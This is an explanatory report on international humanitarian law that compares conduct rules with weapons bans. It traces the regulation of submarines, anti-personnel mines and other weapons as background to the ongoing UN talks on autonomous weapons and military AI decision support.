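# Conduct Rules or Weapons Bans: Two Legal Models for Restricting Military AI

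## The two legal models and the weapons at issue

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, applies in armed conflict. It binds states, armed groups and individuals, and it restricts weapons in two ways. A conduct rule governs how, when or against whom anyone may use a weapon, whatever the weapon is. For example, the rule against attacking civilians applies equally to rifles, missiles and drones. A weapons ban is a treaty rule that forbids a defined category of weapon in all circumstances, such as chemical weapons or anti-personnel mines. It often covers making, storing and selling the weapon as well as using it.

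Governments have chosen between these models, or combined them, for explosive bullets, submarines, poison gas, mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Since 2014 they have argued in Geneva over which model suits autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The most recent round of talks ended on 21 November 2026. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The states agreed to two more years of discussion but did not decide whether the result will be legally binding.

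### Conduct rules: the law of targeting

The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, sets out the conduct rules more fully than any other treaty. Its rules on attacks cover violence in defence as well as in offence, so they also bind an army repelling an invasion.

The basic duty of distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military targets. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge that is a lawful target on the day a tank column needs it may therefore be unlawful to attack a week later. When in doubt, an attacker must treat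 a person as a civilian and presume that the enemy is not using a house, school or place of worship for military purposes. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not aimed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, and attacks with a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Bombing a whole district because it holds several separate military targets is indiscriminate too.

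Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test compares the harm and the advantage the attacker could foresee, so the actual death toll does not prove or disprove a breach.

Finally, the law requires precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must give warning unless circumstances do not permit. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Defenders must also, as far as feasible, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. One side's violations do not release the other from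 its obligations to civilians.

A commander who wants to destroy an ammunition store beside a block of flats has to take the same steps whatever kind of weapon she has. She has to confirm that the building is still an ammunition store and find out, as far as she can, who lives in the flats. She then has to consider whether a smaller bomb or a different hour would spare them, and judge whether the deaths she still expects would be excessive. If families appear on the drone feed, she may have to stop.

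A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and Israel are among those that have not ratified Additional Protocol I. The Protocol also covers only wars between states and certain wars of national liberation, not ordinary civil wars. Customary law, meaning practice that states generally follow and accept as law, fills much of both gaps. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) compiled the customary rules partly because a treaty rule may not apply in a conflict if a state never accepted the treaty. In the resulting study, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck list proportionality as Rule 14, in nearly the same words as the Protocol, and find that it is custom in civil wars as well as wars between states.

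A written submission by the ICRC (2020) pairs the Protocol's targeting articles with the customary rules and notes that the customary rules bind every party to a conflict, whether a state or an armed group. It also distinguishes the duty to take precautions, which extends only to what is feasible, from the prohibition on disproportionate attacks, which is absolute. A commander who has taken all feasible precautions and still expects excessive harm must not attack.

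### Weapons bans: which acts, and when

A ban can forbid up to five main acts: development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use. Early bans often covered only use. The foreword to the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004), an edition of treaty texts, describes how the Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons and later conventions extended the prohibition to the other acts. The scope of bans still varies a good deal between treaties.

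| Treaty | Acts it forbids |
|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological weapons (1925) | Use |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer; the 1925 treaty already outlawed use |
| Protocol on fragments that X-rays cannot detect (1980) | Use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer, use |
| Protocol on blinding laser weapons (1995) | Use, transfer |
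| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | All five, plus acquiring or keeping the weapons and helping anyone else to do what the treaty forbids |

A ban on production already applies in peacetime. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that fills a shell with nerve agent is in breach that day, even if the shell never leaves the depot. Storing an ordinary high-explosive shell breaches nothing, and the legal question about it arises mainly when someone decides to fire it. This difference in timing affects what outsiders can see. An inspector can in principle count what a depot holds, but a decision to attack may take minutes, and most of the evidence about it, such as what the commander knew and expected, stays with the attacker. A production ban also spares soldiers from having to judge under fire whether using the weapon would be lawful, since they do not have it.

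The drawback of a ban is that it also prohibits uses that would otherwise be lawful. An army that lays anti-personnel mines in an empty, fenced and guarded strip of land may harm no civilians, but a total ban forbids that minefield as well as one laid across a village path. Governments that want to keep a weapon tend to make this argument and ask for rules on its use instead.

Bans that cover only use or transfer leave most of the peacetime stages unregulated. The protocol on blinding lasers has no clause on production or stockpiling, so a party could build and store such lasers without breaching it.

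### Precise rules and open standards

Legal texts also differ in how much judgment they leave to the person who applies them. The drafters of a precise rule decide the matter in advance, so applying it means checking a fact. An open standard requires someone to judge whether a particular act has a quality such as reasonableness.

The mine rules that states agreed in 1996 contain some of the most precise provisions in IHL. Mines scattered by artillery or aircraft must have self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms that together leave no more than one activated mine in a thousand working after 120 days. Warning signs around a minefield must measure at least 28 by 20 centimetres, or 15 centimetres a side if square. Certain directional mines may be left unfenced for at most 72 hours, and only if they are close to the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians out. An engineer could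 check compliance with the first two rules by testing the mines and measuring the signs.

Proportionality is an open standard. The Protocol does not quantify "excessive" or specify how many civilian deaths the destruction of a fuel truck could justify. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, in *The principle of proportionality*, counts proportionality among the hardest rules of IHL to apply, because civilian harm and military advantage have little in common. "Feasible" is also an open standard. The protocols on mines and incendiary weapons define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military, but this still leaves the decision to the judgement of the person on the spot.

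Manufacturers can design around a precise rule, and states may need a new treaty when technology changes. An open standard covers weapons that nobody had imagined in 1977, including AI-guided ones, but honest officers can disagree about how it applies to the same facts, and dishonest ones can easily misuse it.

In the treaties, weapons bans are not always more precise than conduct rules. Article 35 of Additional Protocol I sets an open standard, forbidding weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The protocol on incendiary weapons, such as firebombs, contains a quite precise conduct rule that forbids dropping them from the air on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, however important the target is.

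Many treaties also mix the models. The same incendiary protocol lets ground forces fire incendiary weapons at a military target in a populated area if the target is clearly separate from the civilians and the attackers take all feasible precautions. The laser protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, and adds a conduct rule that users of all other military lasers must take all feasible precautions against blinding people. The 1996 mine rules forbid undetectable anti-personnel mines and regulate where and how armies may lay the rest.

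The law of targeting in effect bans the use of any weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military objective, because every attack with it is indiscriminate. This rule is the legal basis of the two-tier approach that many states favour for autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the first tier as a prohibition on autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. The second tier would place limits and requirements on all others. States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

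### Legal review and the Martens clause

Article 36 is one of two provisions of Additional Protocol I that deal with weapons no treaty mentions yet. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to carry out a legal review of whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international rule that binds the state.

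The Article 36 duty to review new weapons belongs to the conduct model, but it applies long before an attack, usually in peacetime. The review draws on both models, since a reviewer has to check whether the design falls into a banned category and then whether soldiers could use it within the targeting rules. Because the article asks whether use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances", a reviewer could find a weapon lawful in open desert and unlawful in a city. The main limit of Article 36 is that each state reviews its own weapons. The article does not require the state to publish the result or show it to another government, and states differ in how they carry out their reviews.

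The other provision is the Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. In the Protocol's version, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers. The preamble to the 1980 treaty on conventional weapons repeats the clause.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause does. On a cautious reading, it only blocks the argument that anything the treaties leave out must be legal. Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, sets out another possible reading, in which the clause outlines the sources from which IHL must be derived. If humanity and conscience are sources in their own right, strong public revulsion at a weapon would carry legal weight before any treaty banned it, and campaigners against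 autonomous weapons have argued along these lines. But governments have no agreed way to establish what the public conscience dictates, so the clause gives commanders no usable instruction.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States hold most of their talks on autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the main text and prohibitions and restrictions in annexed protocols. The five current protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war such as unexploded shells. A state joins by accepting the framework and at least two protocols, and can add others later, so membership varies by protocol. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, counted 126 parties to the Convention in July 2023, of which 119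 had accepted the protocol on fragments and 97 the one on explosive remnants. The treaty originally covered only international conflicts, but in 2001 the parties agreed to extend it to civil wars.

Any party may propose a new protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover. If a majority of the parties agrees, and that majority is at least eighteen states, the UN Secretary-General calls a conference open to all states. Supporters of new rules on autonomous weapons have mostly had a sixth protocol in mind.

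The obstacle to a new protocol is that the parties decide by consensus, which gives each state a veto. The veto comes from practice, as Article 8 has no clause granting it. In 1980 the delegates could not agree on how to vote, so they adopted the Convention without a vote. A United Nations record of the 2001 review conference contains a statement that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had taken no decision by vote, and the practice has continued. One government can stop a text that 127 others support, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report on the November conference.

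By contrast, the United Nations rules of procedure for the first meeting of the Convention on Cluster Munitions require parties to try to reach general agreement but then allow a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance.

The argument for consensus is that a rule the main arms producers have accepted may restrain more weapons than a stricter one they ignore. The drafters of the CCW stressed in its preamble that they wanted all states to join, "especially the militarily significant States". But consensus also lets the states with the most to lose from a rule decide whether it exists. Katja Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026) that great powers can hold back the majority by keeping the subject inside the CCW. Agreement is still possible. On 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the CCW's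 expert group on autonomous weapons adopted by consensus the final report on its three years of work on the elements of a possible instrument.

### Autonomous weapons and AI decision support

Two uses of military AI raise the choice between the models most directly, and public debate often runs them together.

One example of an autonomous weapon is a drone that circles over twenty square kilometres of front for an hour and dives on any vehicle whose shape and heat match an enemy tank. The operator chooses the area, the hour and the type of target, but not the particular tank, and may learn only afterwards which one the drone hit. The same aircraft with the same warhead is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot steers it by remote control.

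AI decision support is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide. For example, it might sort through hours of drone video and intercepted calls and give an officer a ranked list of buildings, each with an estimate of how likely it is to hide a rocket launcher. The officer then chooses which building an aircraft will bomb.

Creutz explains the usual terms for the human role. A person *in the loop* must approve each use of lethal force, while a person *on the loop* watches and can step in. If the person is *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after activation. A weapon with a person on the loop fires unless that person stops it, so it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Creutz also notes that a weapon can be autonomous without AI by following pre-programmed steps.

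Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and small differences in wording change what it covers. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper for the November conference, defines them by their functions of selecting targets and applying force to them. Other definitions also require that the weapon identify the target. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore want to keep "identify" because dropping it could bring guided missiles under the rules, while New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others think that selecting already includes identifying. Under the shorter wording, a landmine comes close to being an autonomous weapon, since it goes off without anyone choosing the victim.

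Such differences make it hard to say whether autonomous weapons are already in use. The ICRC says they are a reality and their use is widespread and growing. Creutz finds it unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has yet killed anyone in battle. They can both be right if the ICRC counts weapons with some human supervision and Creutz does not. Creutz lists Israel's use of the Lavender system, which helped identify suspected Hamas members, among the incidents people usually cite. Lavender counts as decision support as long as people decide on the strikes.

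The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons matters because the targeting duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". With decision support, that person is still the officer at the screen, and the legal question is whether she did everything feasible to verify the software's output. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision comes at activation, perhaps an hour before the strike, when no one yet knows who will be near the target. She must either judge proportionality in advance for a whole area and period or leave part of that judgement to the machine. In the UN talks, the term for what the law should require of people at this point is "human judgement and control".

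### Four questions for comparing the cases

The history of submarines, mines, lasers and poison gas offers evidence about which model works, provided the cases are compared on the same points: how the rule defined the weapon or conduct, who could check compliance, whether states obeyed, and which states did not join.

Most disputes depend on how a rule defines what it covers. The laser protocol covers weapons specifically designed to blind, but not blinding as a side effect of other lawful uses of lasers, so a case under it may depend on the designer's purpose. A definition can also depend on a measurable property, as with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, or on the circumstances of an attack, as with the targeting rules.

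Verification means that other states or an independent body check whether a party is keeping its obligations. Some treaties provide for inspectors, but the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war provides only that parties will consult one another about problems. The main supervision system in Additional Protocol I depends on a Protecting Power, a neutral state that one side appoints and the other accepts, or on a substitute that also needs the parties' consent.

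Compliance, meaning whether parties keep their obligations, is separate from verification, because states can obey a rule that nobody checks or break one that inspectors enforce. It is harder to establish why states complied than whether they did. If armies never used a weapon, the treaty may have restrained them or they may never have wanted it, and these two explanations lead to opposite lessons for AI.

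Which states stay out of a ban matters more than how many join, because a ban without the main producers and users leaves most of the weapons where they were. Membership also affects what states owe each other in war. Under Article 7 of the CCW, parties to a protocol remain bound by it towards one another even when a state that has not accepted it is also fighting. They are bound by it towards that state only if it accepts the protocol, applies it and notifies the UN.

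## Submarine warfare: a conduct rule for a new weapon

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could attack enemy warships without warning but had to treat merchant ships as civilian. Its captain could stop a merchant ship, search it and take it into port, where a prize court decided whether his country could keep the ship and cargo. According to *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*, by the former US Navy lawyer Robertson, the captain could sink the ship only in special circumstances, and only after moving the passengers, crew and ship's papers to a place of safety.

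Surface ships could follow this rule even in hard conditions. *The Ethics of War and the Law of the Sea* (Goodman, 2020) describes how German sailors pulled Goodman's grandfather out of freezing water and rescued more than a hundred other sailors in December 1916, after the raider *Möwe* intercepted the British steamer *Georgic* far off Newfoundland.

The rule was poorly suited to submarines. During the First World War, Germany declared large zones of the Atlantic in which its submarines sank merchant ships without warning. It argued that merchant ships sailing in convoy, or under orders to attack submarines, were doing the work of warships. Britain and the United States rejected this argument and insisted that submarines, like other warships, had to stop and search merchant ships.

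### From abolition to a conduct rule

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing the submarine. Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, quote the British delegate Lord Lee, who called it "a weapon of murder and piracy" and said it could not rescue even women and children from the ships it sank. Lee denied that Britain had selfish motives, but the country depended on imports by sea and plainly had much to gain from abolition. The French, Italian, Japanese and American delegations condemned Germany's conduct, but their countries kept their submarines.

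The conference then drafted a narrower prohibition, which let navies keep submarines but not use them against merchant shipping. The draft treaty's stated reason was that the war had shown submarines could not be used this way lawfully. Anyone who broke the rules on attacking merchant ships could be tried "as if for an act of piracy". France did not ratify the treaty, and it never entered into force.

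During the drafting, the Italian delegate, Senator Schanzer, asked for a definition of a merchant ship. The American Elihu Root replied that no term in international law "had been better understood" and that a definition would only weaken it. The delegates left the term undefined.

In 1930 the same five powers gave up the prohibition and agreed on a conduct rule instead. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty requires submarines to follow the same rules towards merchant ships as surface vessels. A warship may not sink or disable a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if, in the sea and weather at the time, land or another ship is close enough to make the people in them safe. The 1930 text dropped the threat of criminal trial,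 as the defence pointed out in a closing speech at Nuremberg (Harvard Law School Library, *Transcript for IMT*).

Most of the treaty expired in 1936, but Article 22 remained in force, and the powers restated it in the London Protocol, which any state could join. The UK government's *Submarine Warfare 1936 Status list* shows that Germany joined on 23 November 1936 and the Soviet Union three months later. By the outbreak of war, 48 states had accepted the rule, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Italy. China had not accepted it, but every major submarine power had, so the rule did not fail for lack of members. The protocol provided no inspectors and no body to investigate sinkings.

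### Why obeying exposed the submarine

A submarine of the 1930s was slow under water, lightly armed and easy to damage. Its main protection was concealment, and each step the rule required took some of that protection away.

The captain had to surface within sight of the merchant ship and signal it to stop, which gave its radio operator time to report the submarine's position. To search the ship, he had to send part of his small crew across in a boat while the submarine waited on the surface. If he decided to sink it, he first had to find a safe place for the people on board. The submarine had no room for them, and lifeboats in mid-ocean did not count as safe. He could wait for another vessel, tow the lifeboats towards land, or let the ship go. A 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article concluded that an ordinary submarine on its own could not provide a place of safety in the open sea. Robertson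 believes naval planners had known since before the First World War that submarines could not carry out a traditional visit and search, and that the negotiators of 1930 and 1936 "papered over" the problem.

The sinking of the British troopship *Laconia* in September 1942 shows the danger. When the commander of the German submarine U-156 learned that the ship had been carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners of war, he radioed for help in plain language and promised not to attack rescuers. Other German submarines joined him and towed lifeboats towards Africa. On 16 September an American bomber found U-156 towing lifeboats under a white flag with a red cross, and attacked it on orders from the bomber's base. The next day Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, forbade his captains to try to rescue survivors.

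Measures to protect merchant ships made the rule even harder to keep. The British Admiralty armed its merchant ships, and a single hit from a deck gun could leave a surfaced submarine unable to dive. Ships in convoy had escorts that would attack any submarine that surfaced to give a warning. The Admiralty also told merchant ships to report submarine sightings by radio, and on 1 October 1939 it announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible. Its 1938 handbook for ships' masters allowed them to fire first once the enemy had adopted a policy of sinking without warning, and the Admiralty told them in later instructions that the enemy had done so.

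These measures also weakened the ships' legal protection. The lawyers who drafted Article 22 recorded in 1930 that "merchant vessel" did not include a ship taking part in hostilities in a way that cost it its immunity, but the article does not list such acts. A gun on the stern might be there only for defence. The US Navy's 1955 manual let commanders attack an armed merchant ship without warning if they had reason to believe that it had used or would use its guns offensively. The 1987 manual dropped this condition on the ground, given in its official commentary, that nobody could tell an offensive gun from a defensive one. Because Root's term was undefined, a submarine captain had to decide whether an armed ship still counted as a merchant vessel, usually without the facts he needed.

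### The rule in war

The rule's first test came in the Spanish Civil War, when submarines sank neutral merchant ships without warning. The leading European powers other than Germany and Italy agreed at Nyon in 1937 to attack and, if possible, destroy any submarine that did this. This was a rare case in which states with strong navies, outside the war, were willing to enforce the rule at sea.

When the Second World War began, Germany's naval regulations reproduced the Protocol almost word for word. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, the German submarine U-30 nevertheless torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning, and more than a hundred people died. The commander later said he had taken the ship for an armed merchant cruiser. Germany denied responsibility, and the Allies could not prove otherwise until after the war.

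Dönitz's early orders allowed his captains to attack merchant ships that sailed in convoy, refused to stop, or used their radios on sighting a submarine. On 17 October 1939, six weeks into the war, the captains received permission to attack any ship they were certain was an enemy merchant ship, on the ground that they had to expect every such ship to ram them or resist in some other way. Germany also declared a large operational zone in the North Atlantic and disclaimed responsibility for harm to any ship there, including neutral ones.

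Britain followed on 8 May 1940 with an order to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark. The United States had told the Washington conference that it "would never desire its navy to undertake unlimited submarine warfare". Fenrick, who commented on the Mallisons' paper, notes that American submarines carried rules requiring compliance until Pearl Harbor. On 7 December 1941 the Chief of Naval Operations secretly ordered the Pacific Fleet to "EXECUTE AGAINST JAPAN UNRESTRICTED AIR AND SUBMARINE WARFARE". According to *Du protocole de Londres au Laconia Befehl*, an article on the French military history site Theatrum Belli, the US Navy's lawyers had recognised that this would violate the Protocol and prepared justifications for it. Japan did not observe the rule either.

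### The judgment on Dönitz

In 1946 the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried Dönitz, who had risen to command the German navy. The prosecution charged him, among other things, with waging unrestricted submarine warfare contrary to the Protocol.

The judges declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, often escorted them, and made them part of its intelligence network. They held that sinking neutral ships in the operational zones breached the Protocol, because the states that wrote it knew navies had used such zones in the First World War but made no exception for them. They found insufficient proof that Dönitz had ordered the killing of survivors, though they censured his orders as ambiguous. They also held that his orders against rescue breached the Protocol. The defence had argued that stopping to rescue people endangered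 the submarine. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a captain who could not rescue the people on board must not sink the ship and should let it pass "harmless before his periscope".

Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, had meanwhile obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Harbin recounts in *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* that the American judge Francis Biddle insisted on putting the questions to him. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. He added that American submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so would create "undue additional hazard" or keep them from their next mission. Citing these answers and the British order of May 1940, the Tribunal did not base any part of Dönitz's sentence on his breaches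 of submarine law. It gave him ten years for his other crimes, which included waging aggressive war.

Lawyers drew opposite conclusions from the judgment. Alex Kerr, an American naval officer, wrote in 1955 that the Protocol was "defunct". Robertson replied a year later that the judges had only reduced a punishment, and that nobody can be guilty of breaking a rule that no longer exists. Robertson's legal argument is stronger, but the judgment did little for enforcement. When both sides break a rule, the winners, who run the only court that can punish anyone, must either punish the loser for something they also did or let the breach go. A commander who expects the enemy to break the rule too therefore has little reason to fear a trial.

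Courts were firmer about the killing of survivors. In 1945 a British military court sentenced the captain of U-852 and two of his officers to death for machine-gunning survivors of the Greek steamer *Peleus*. But Mallison and Mallison point out that nobody stood trial for American forces' killing of shipwrecked Japanese after the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in 1943, so courts enforced even this rule only against the defeated.

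### Did the rule fail?

The usual lesson from this history is that a conduct rule fails when obeying it removes the weapon's military value. The legal scholar Julius Stone thought it pointless for powers with superior surface fleets to expect weaker navies to give up submarine attacks on merchant shipping. Harbin, a US Navy lawyer, argues that keeping impractical rules undermines respect for law in general.

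The best evidence for this view comes from comparing submarines with surface ships in the same navy. Germany also used disguised surface raiders to attack merchant shipping, and the official British naval historian, Stephen Roskill, judged that all but one of their captains had acted with due regard for international law. These captains served the same government in the same war as the submarine captains and had to obey essentially the same rule, but their ships could take prisoners on board and did not depend on staying under water.

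Retaliation is a competing explanation, since Germany could cite a British measure for each step it took in the Atlantic. It fits the Pacific less well, because the United States issued its order on the first day of the war there, before anyone could know how Japanese submarines would behave.

Mallison and Mallison dispute that there was a wholesale breach. In their view, the Protocol never protected ships that took part in the war effort, and by 1940 nearly all Atlantic shipping did, including most neutral ships. This reading has support in the jurists' report of 1930. However, it preserves the rule by leaving it almost no ships to protect, and the Tribunal did not accept it for neutral ships.

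The rule is still law, which is the main reply to the pessimists. No party has renounced it, and governments that pleaded reprisal in wartime were admitting that their acts would otherwise be unlawful. Fiji and Tonga confirmed in the 1970s that they were bound. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*, which reproduces the ICRC's entry for the treaty, lists it as in force with 53 parties. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of naval law by legal and naval experts, repeats the rule's substance. In September 2026, *Naval warfare*, a document from the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law, reaffirmed that nobody may attack merchant ships unless they become military objectives. It came out of consultations that Egypt, Indonesia and the ICRC co-chaired.

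But the rule survived partly by being weakened. The 1987 US manual lets a submarine sink a merchant ship without providing for its crew if the enemy has integrated its shipping into its war effort and obeying the rule would put the submarine in imminent danger or "otherwise preclude mission accomplishment". The 2017 edition excuses submarines from searching for survivors when this would cause "undue additional hazard", the phrase Nimitz used at Nuremberg. Robertson concluded that the 1987 manual's similar rules for surface ships left the Protocol covering only defenceless merchant ships whose sinking without warning would bring no clear military advantage. The ICRC judges that the 1936 treaty "proved insufficient".

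States never agreed to ban submarines, so the case does not show that a ban would have worked better. France, Italy, Japan and the United States chose to keep their submarines when Britain proposed abolition. Lena Trabucco, in an essay in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025), argues that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. The important factor for submarines was how much of their value the rule took away. Requiring a person to approve every strike would similarly take away much of an autonomous weapon's value, since one of its attractions is that it can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link.

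Pressure from outsiders may also affect compliance. The legal historian Howard Levie, whom Harbin quotes, predicted that the parties to another world war would again find reasons not to apply the Protocol, but that neutral states might secure compliance in a smaller war. The Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s gives limited support to the second prediction. Both sides attacked neutral merchant ships in the Gulf, though not with submarines. When diplomacy failed to stop the Iranian attacks, the United States and other states sent warships to escort their own vessels.

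## Mines and cluster munitions: from conduct rules to bans

Anti-personnel mines offer something close to a controlled comparison of the two models, because two treaties have governed them side by side since 1999. Amended Protocol II, which the CCW's parties agreed in 1996, lets armies use these mines but regulates how they build, lay and clear them. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, bans them entirely. Many states have joined both treaties. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined only the protocol, and several of the heaviest users of mines have joined neither.

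An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. The soldier who lays it decides where it goes but not who sets it off, and it can stay live for decades. A commander can follow every targeting rule when laying a minefield, and the mines may still kill a child gathering firewood there ten years later.

### The 1996 protocol

The CCW's first mine protocol, from 1980, did little more than forbid indiscriminate use, and it did not cover civil wars. The 1996 version covers civil wars, where it binds armed groups as well as governments, whereas the Ottawa Convention binds only states. The 1996 protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person".

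The protocol addresses mines that cannot be detected and mines that stay active after the fighting ends. Every anti-personnel mine must produce a metal-detector signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron. An army may lay mines without a self-destruct timer only inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers watch, and it must clear them before it leaves. Mines scattered by artillery or aircraft must always self-destruct. At most one in ten self-destructing mines may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

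Armies must also record where they lay mines and clear them without delay once active hostilities end. Parties may not transfer mines that the protocol forbids, or give any mine to an armed group, but they may keep making and storing mines that meet the standards. They could postpone the detectability and self-destruction rules for up to nine years, as China and Pakistan did.

The treaty provides for no inspections, only a yearly conference, national reports and a promise to consult one another about problems. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the manufacturer's claims about how reliably a mine's timer works. The fencing rule is weakest when minefields matter most, because an army driven out of an area by enemy action need not keep guarding its minefields there and may lawfully leave live mines behind.

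India and Pakistan, both parties to the protocol, put it to a large-scale test when they mined long stretches of their border after the attack on India's parliament in December 2001. The mines killed and maimed soldiers and farmers on both sides, even though the rules required fences and warning signs.

### The Ottawa process

Campaigners and a group of mostly middle-sized governments thought the 1996 protocol far too weak. They blamed the consensus rule, which let any state that relied on mines limit the text to what its army already did. In October 1996, five months after the parties adopted the protocol, Canada invited about fifty sympathetic governments to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to come back in December 1997 to sign a ban that nobody had yet negotiated.

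Austria wrote the first drafts of the mine ban treaty, and delegates finished it in less than three weeks in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a total ban took full part, so they already agreed on the principle. The delegates adopted the final text without a vote, but they knew that no single government could block it because the rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance.

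In Oslo, the United States asked for major changes, including an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, a definition that would exempt the anti-personnel mines it packed with anti-tank mines, and a broader right to withdraw in wartime. It could have blocked the treaty in the CCW until it got them, but in Oslo the other states refused and it left the negotiations. The conference adopted the convention the next day, 18 September 1997, and 122 states signed it on 3 December.

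### What the ban covers

The convention's definition is almost the same as the protocol's, but it omits the word "primarily". Under the 1996 wording, a government could argue that a mine built mainly to stop vehicles fell outside the definition even if it also exploded under a person's foot. Several governments said they had wanted "primarily" only to exempt anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tries to lift or disarm it. The Ottawa drafters wrote an explicit exception for such mines instead.

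The Ottawa Convention defines an anti-handling device as one that activates when somebody tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it. A farmer who brushes against a hidden tripwire does not intentionally disturb the mine. The ICRC and many parties conclude that an anti-vehicle mine is an anti-personnel mine if an unintentional touch can set it off. A smaller group holds that the ban does not cover mines designed for vehicles, however sensitive their fuses, and the parties have never settled the question.

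The ban also excludes mines that a soldier fires by hand. The Claymore, a directional mine that sprays steel balls, is lawful when a soldier watches the target and presses a switch, but illegal when fitted with a tripwire. The definition depends on whether a soldier or the victim triggers the explosion, which helps explain a proposal to reuse it for autonomous weapons.

Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. They have four years to destroy their stocks, apart from a small number kept for training. They have ten years to clear mined land, with extensions if the other parties agree, and must mark and fence it until then. Each year they must report how many mines they hold, by type, where the mined areas are, and their progress in converting or closing mine factories.

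| | Amended Protocol II (1996) | Ottawa Convention (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Mines covered | All mines, with the strictest rules for anti-personnel mines | Anti-personnel mines only |
| Use | Allowed if the mine is detectable and either self-destructs or lies in a fenced, guarded area | Forbidden |
| Production and stocks | Allowed for mines that meet the standards | Forbidden; destruction within four years |
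| Clearance | Without delay after active hostilities | Within ten years, unless extended |
| Outside checks | Consultation between parties | Requests for clarification, then fact-finding missions |
| Withdrawal during a war | No effect until the war ends | No effect until the war ends |

Under the Mine Ban Convention, a party that suspects another of a violation can send it a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, a meeting of the parties can decide by majority vote to send up to nine experts to investigate on the suspected party's territory for up to two weeks. The parties never sent such a mission in the convention's first twenty-five years.

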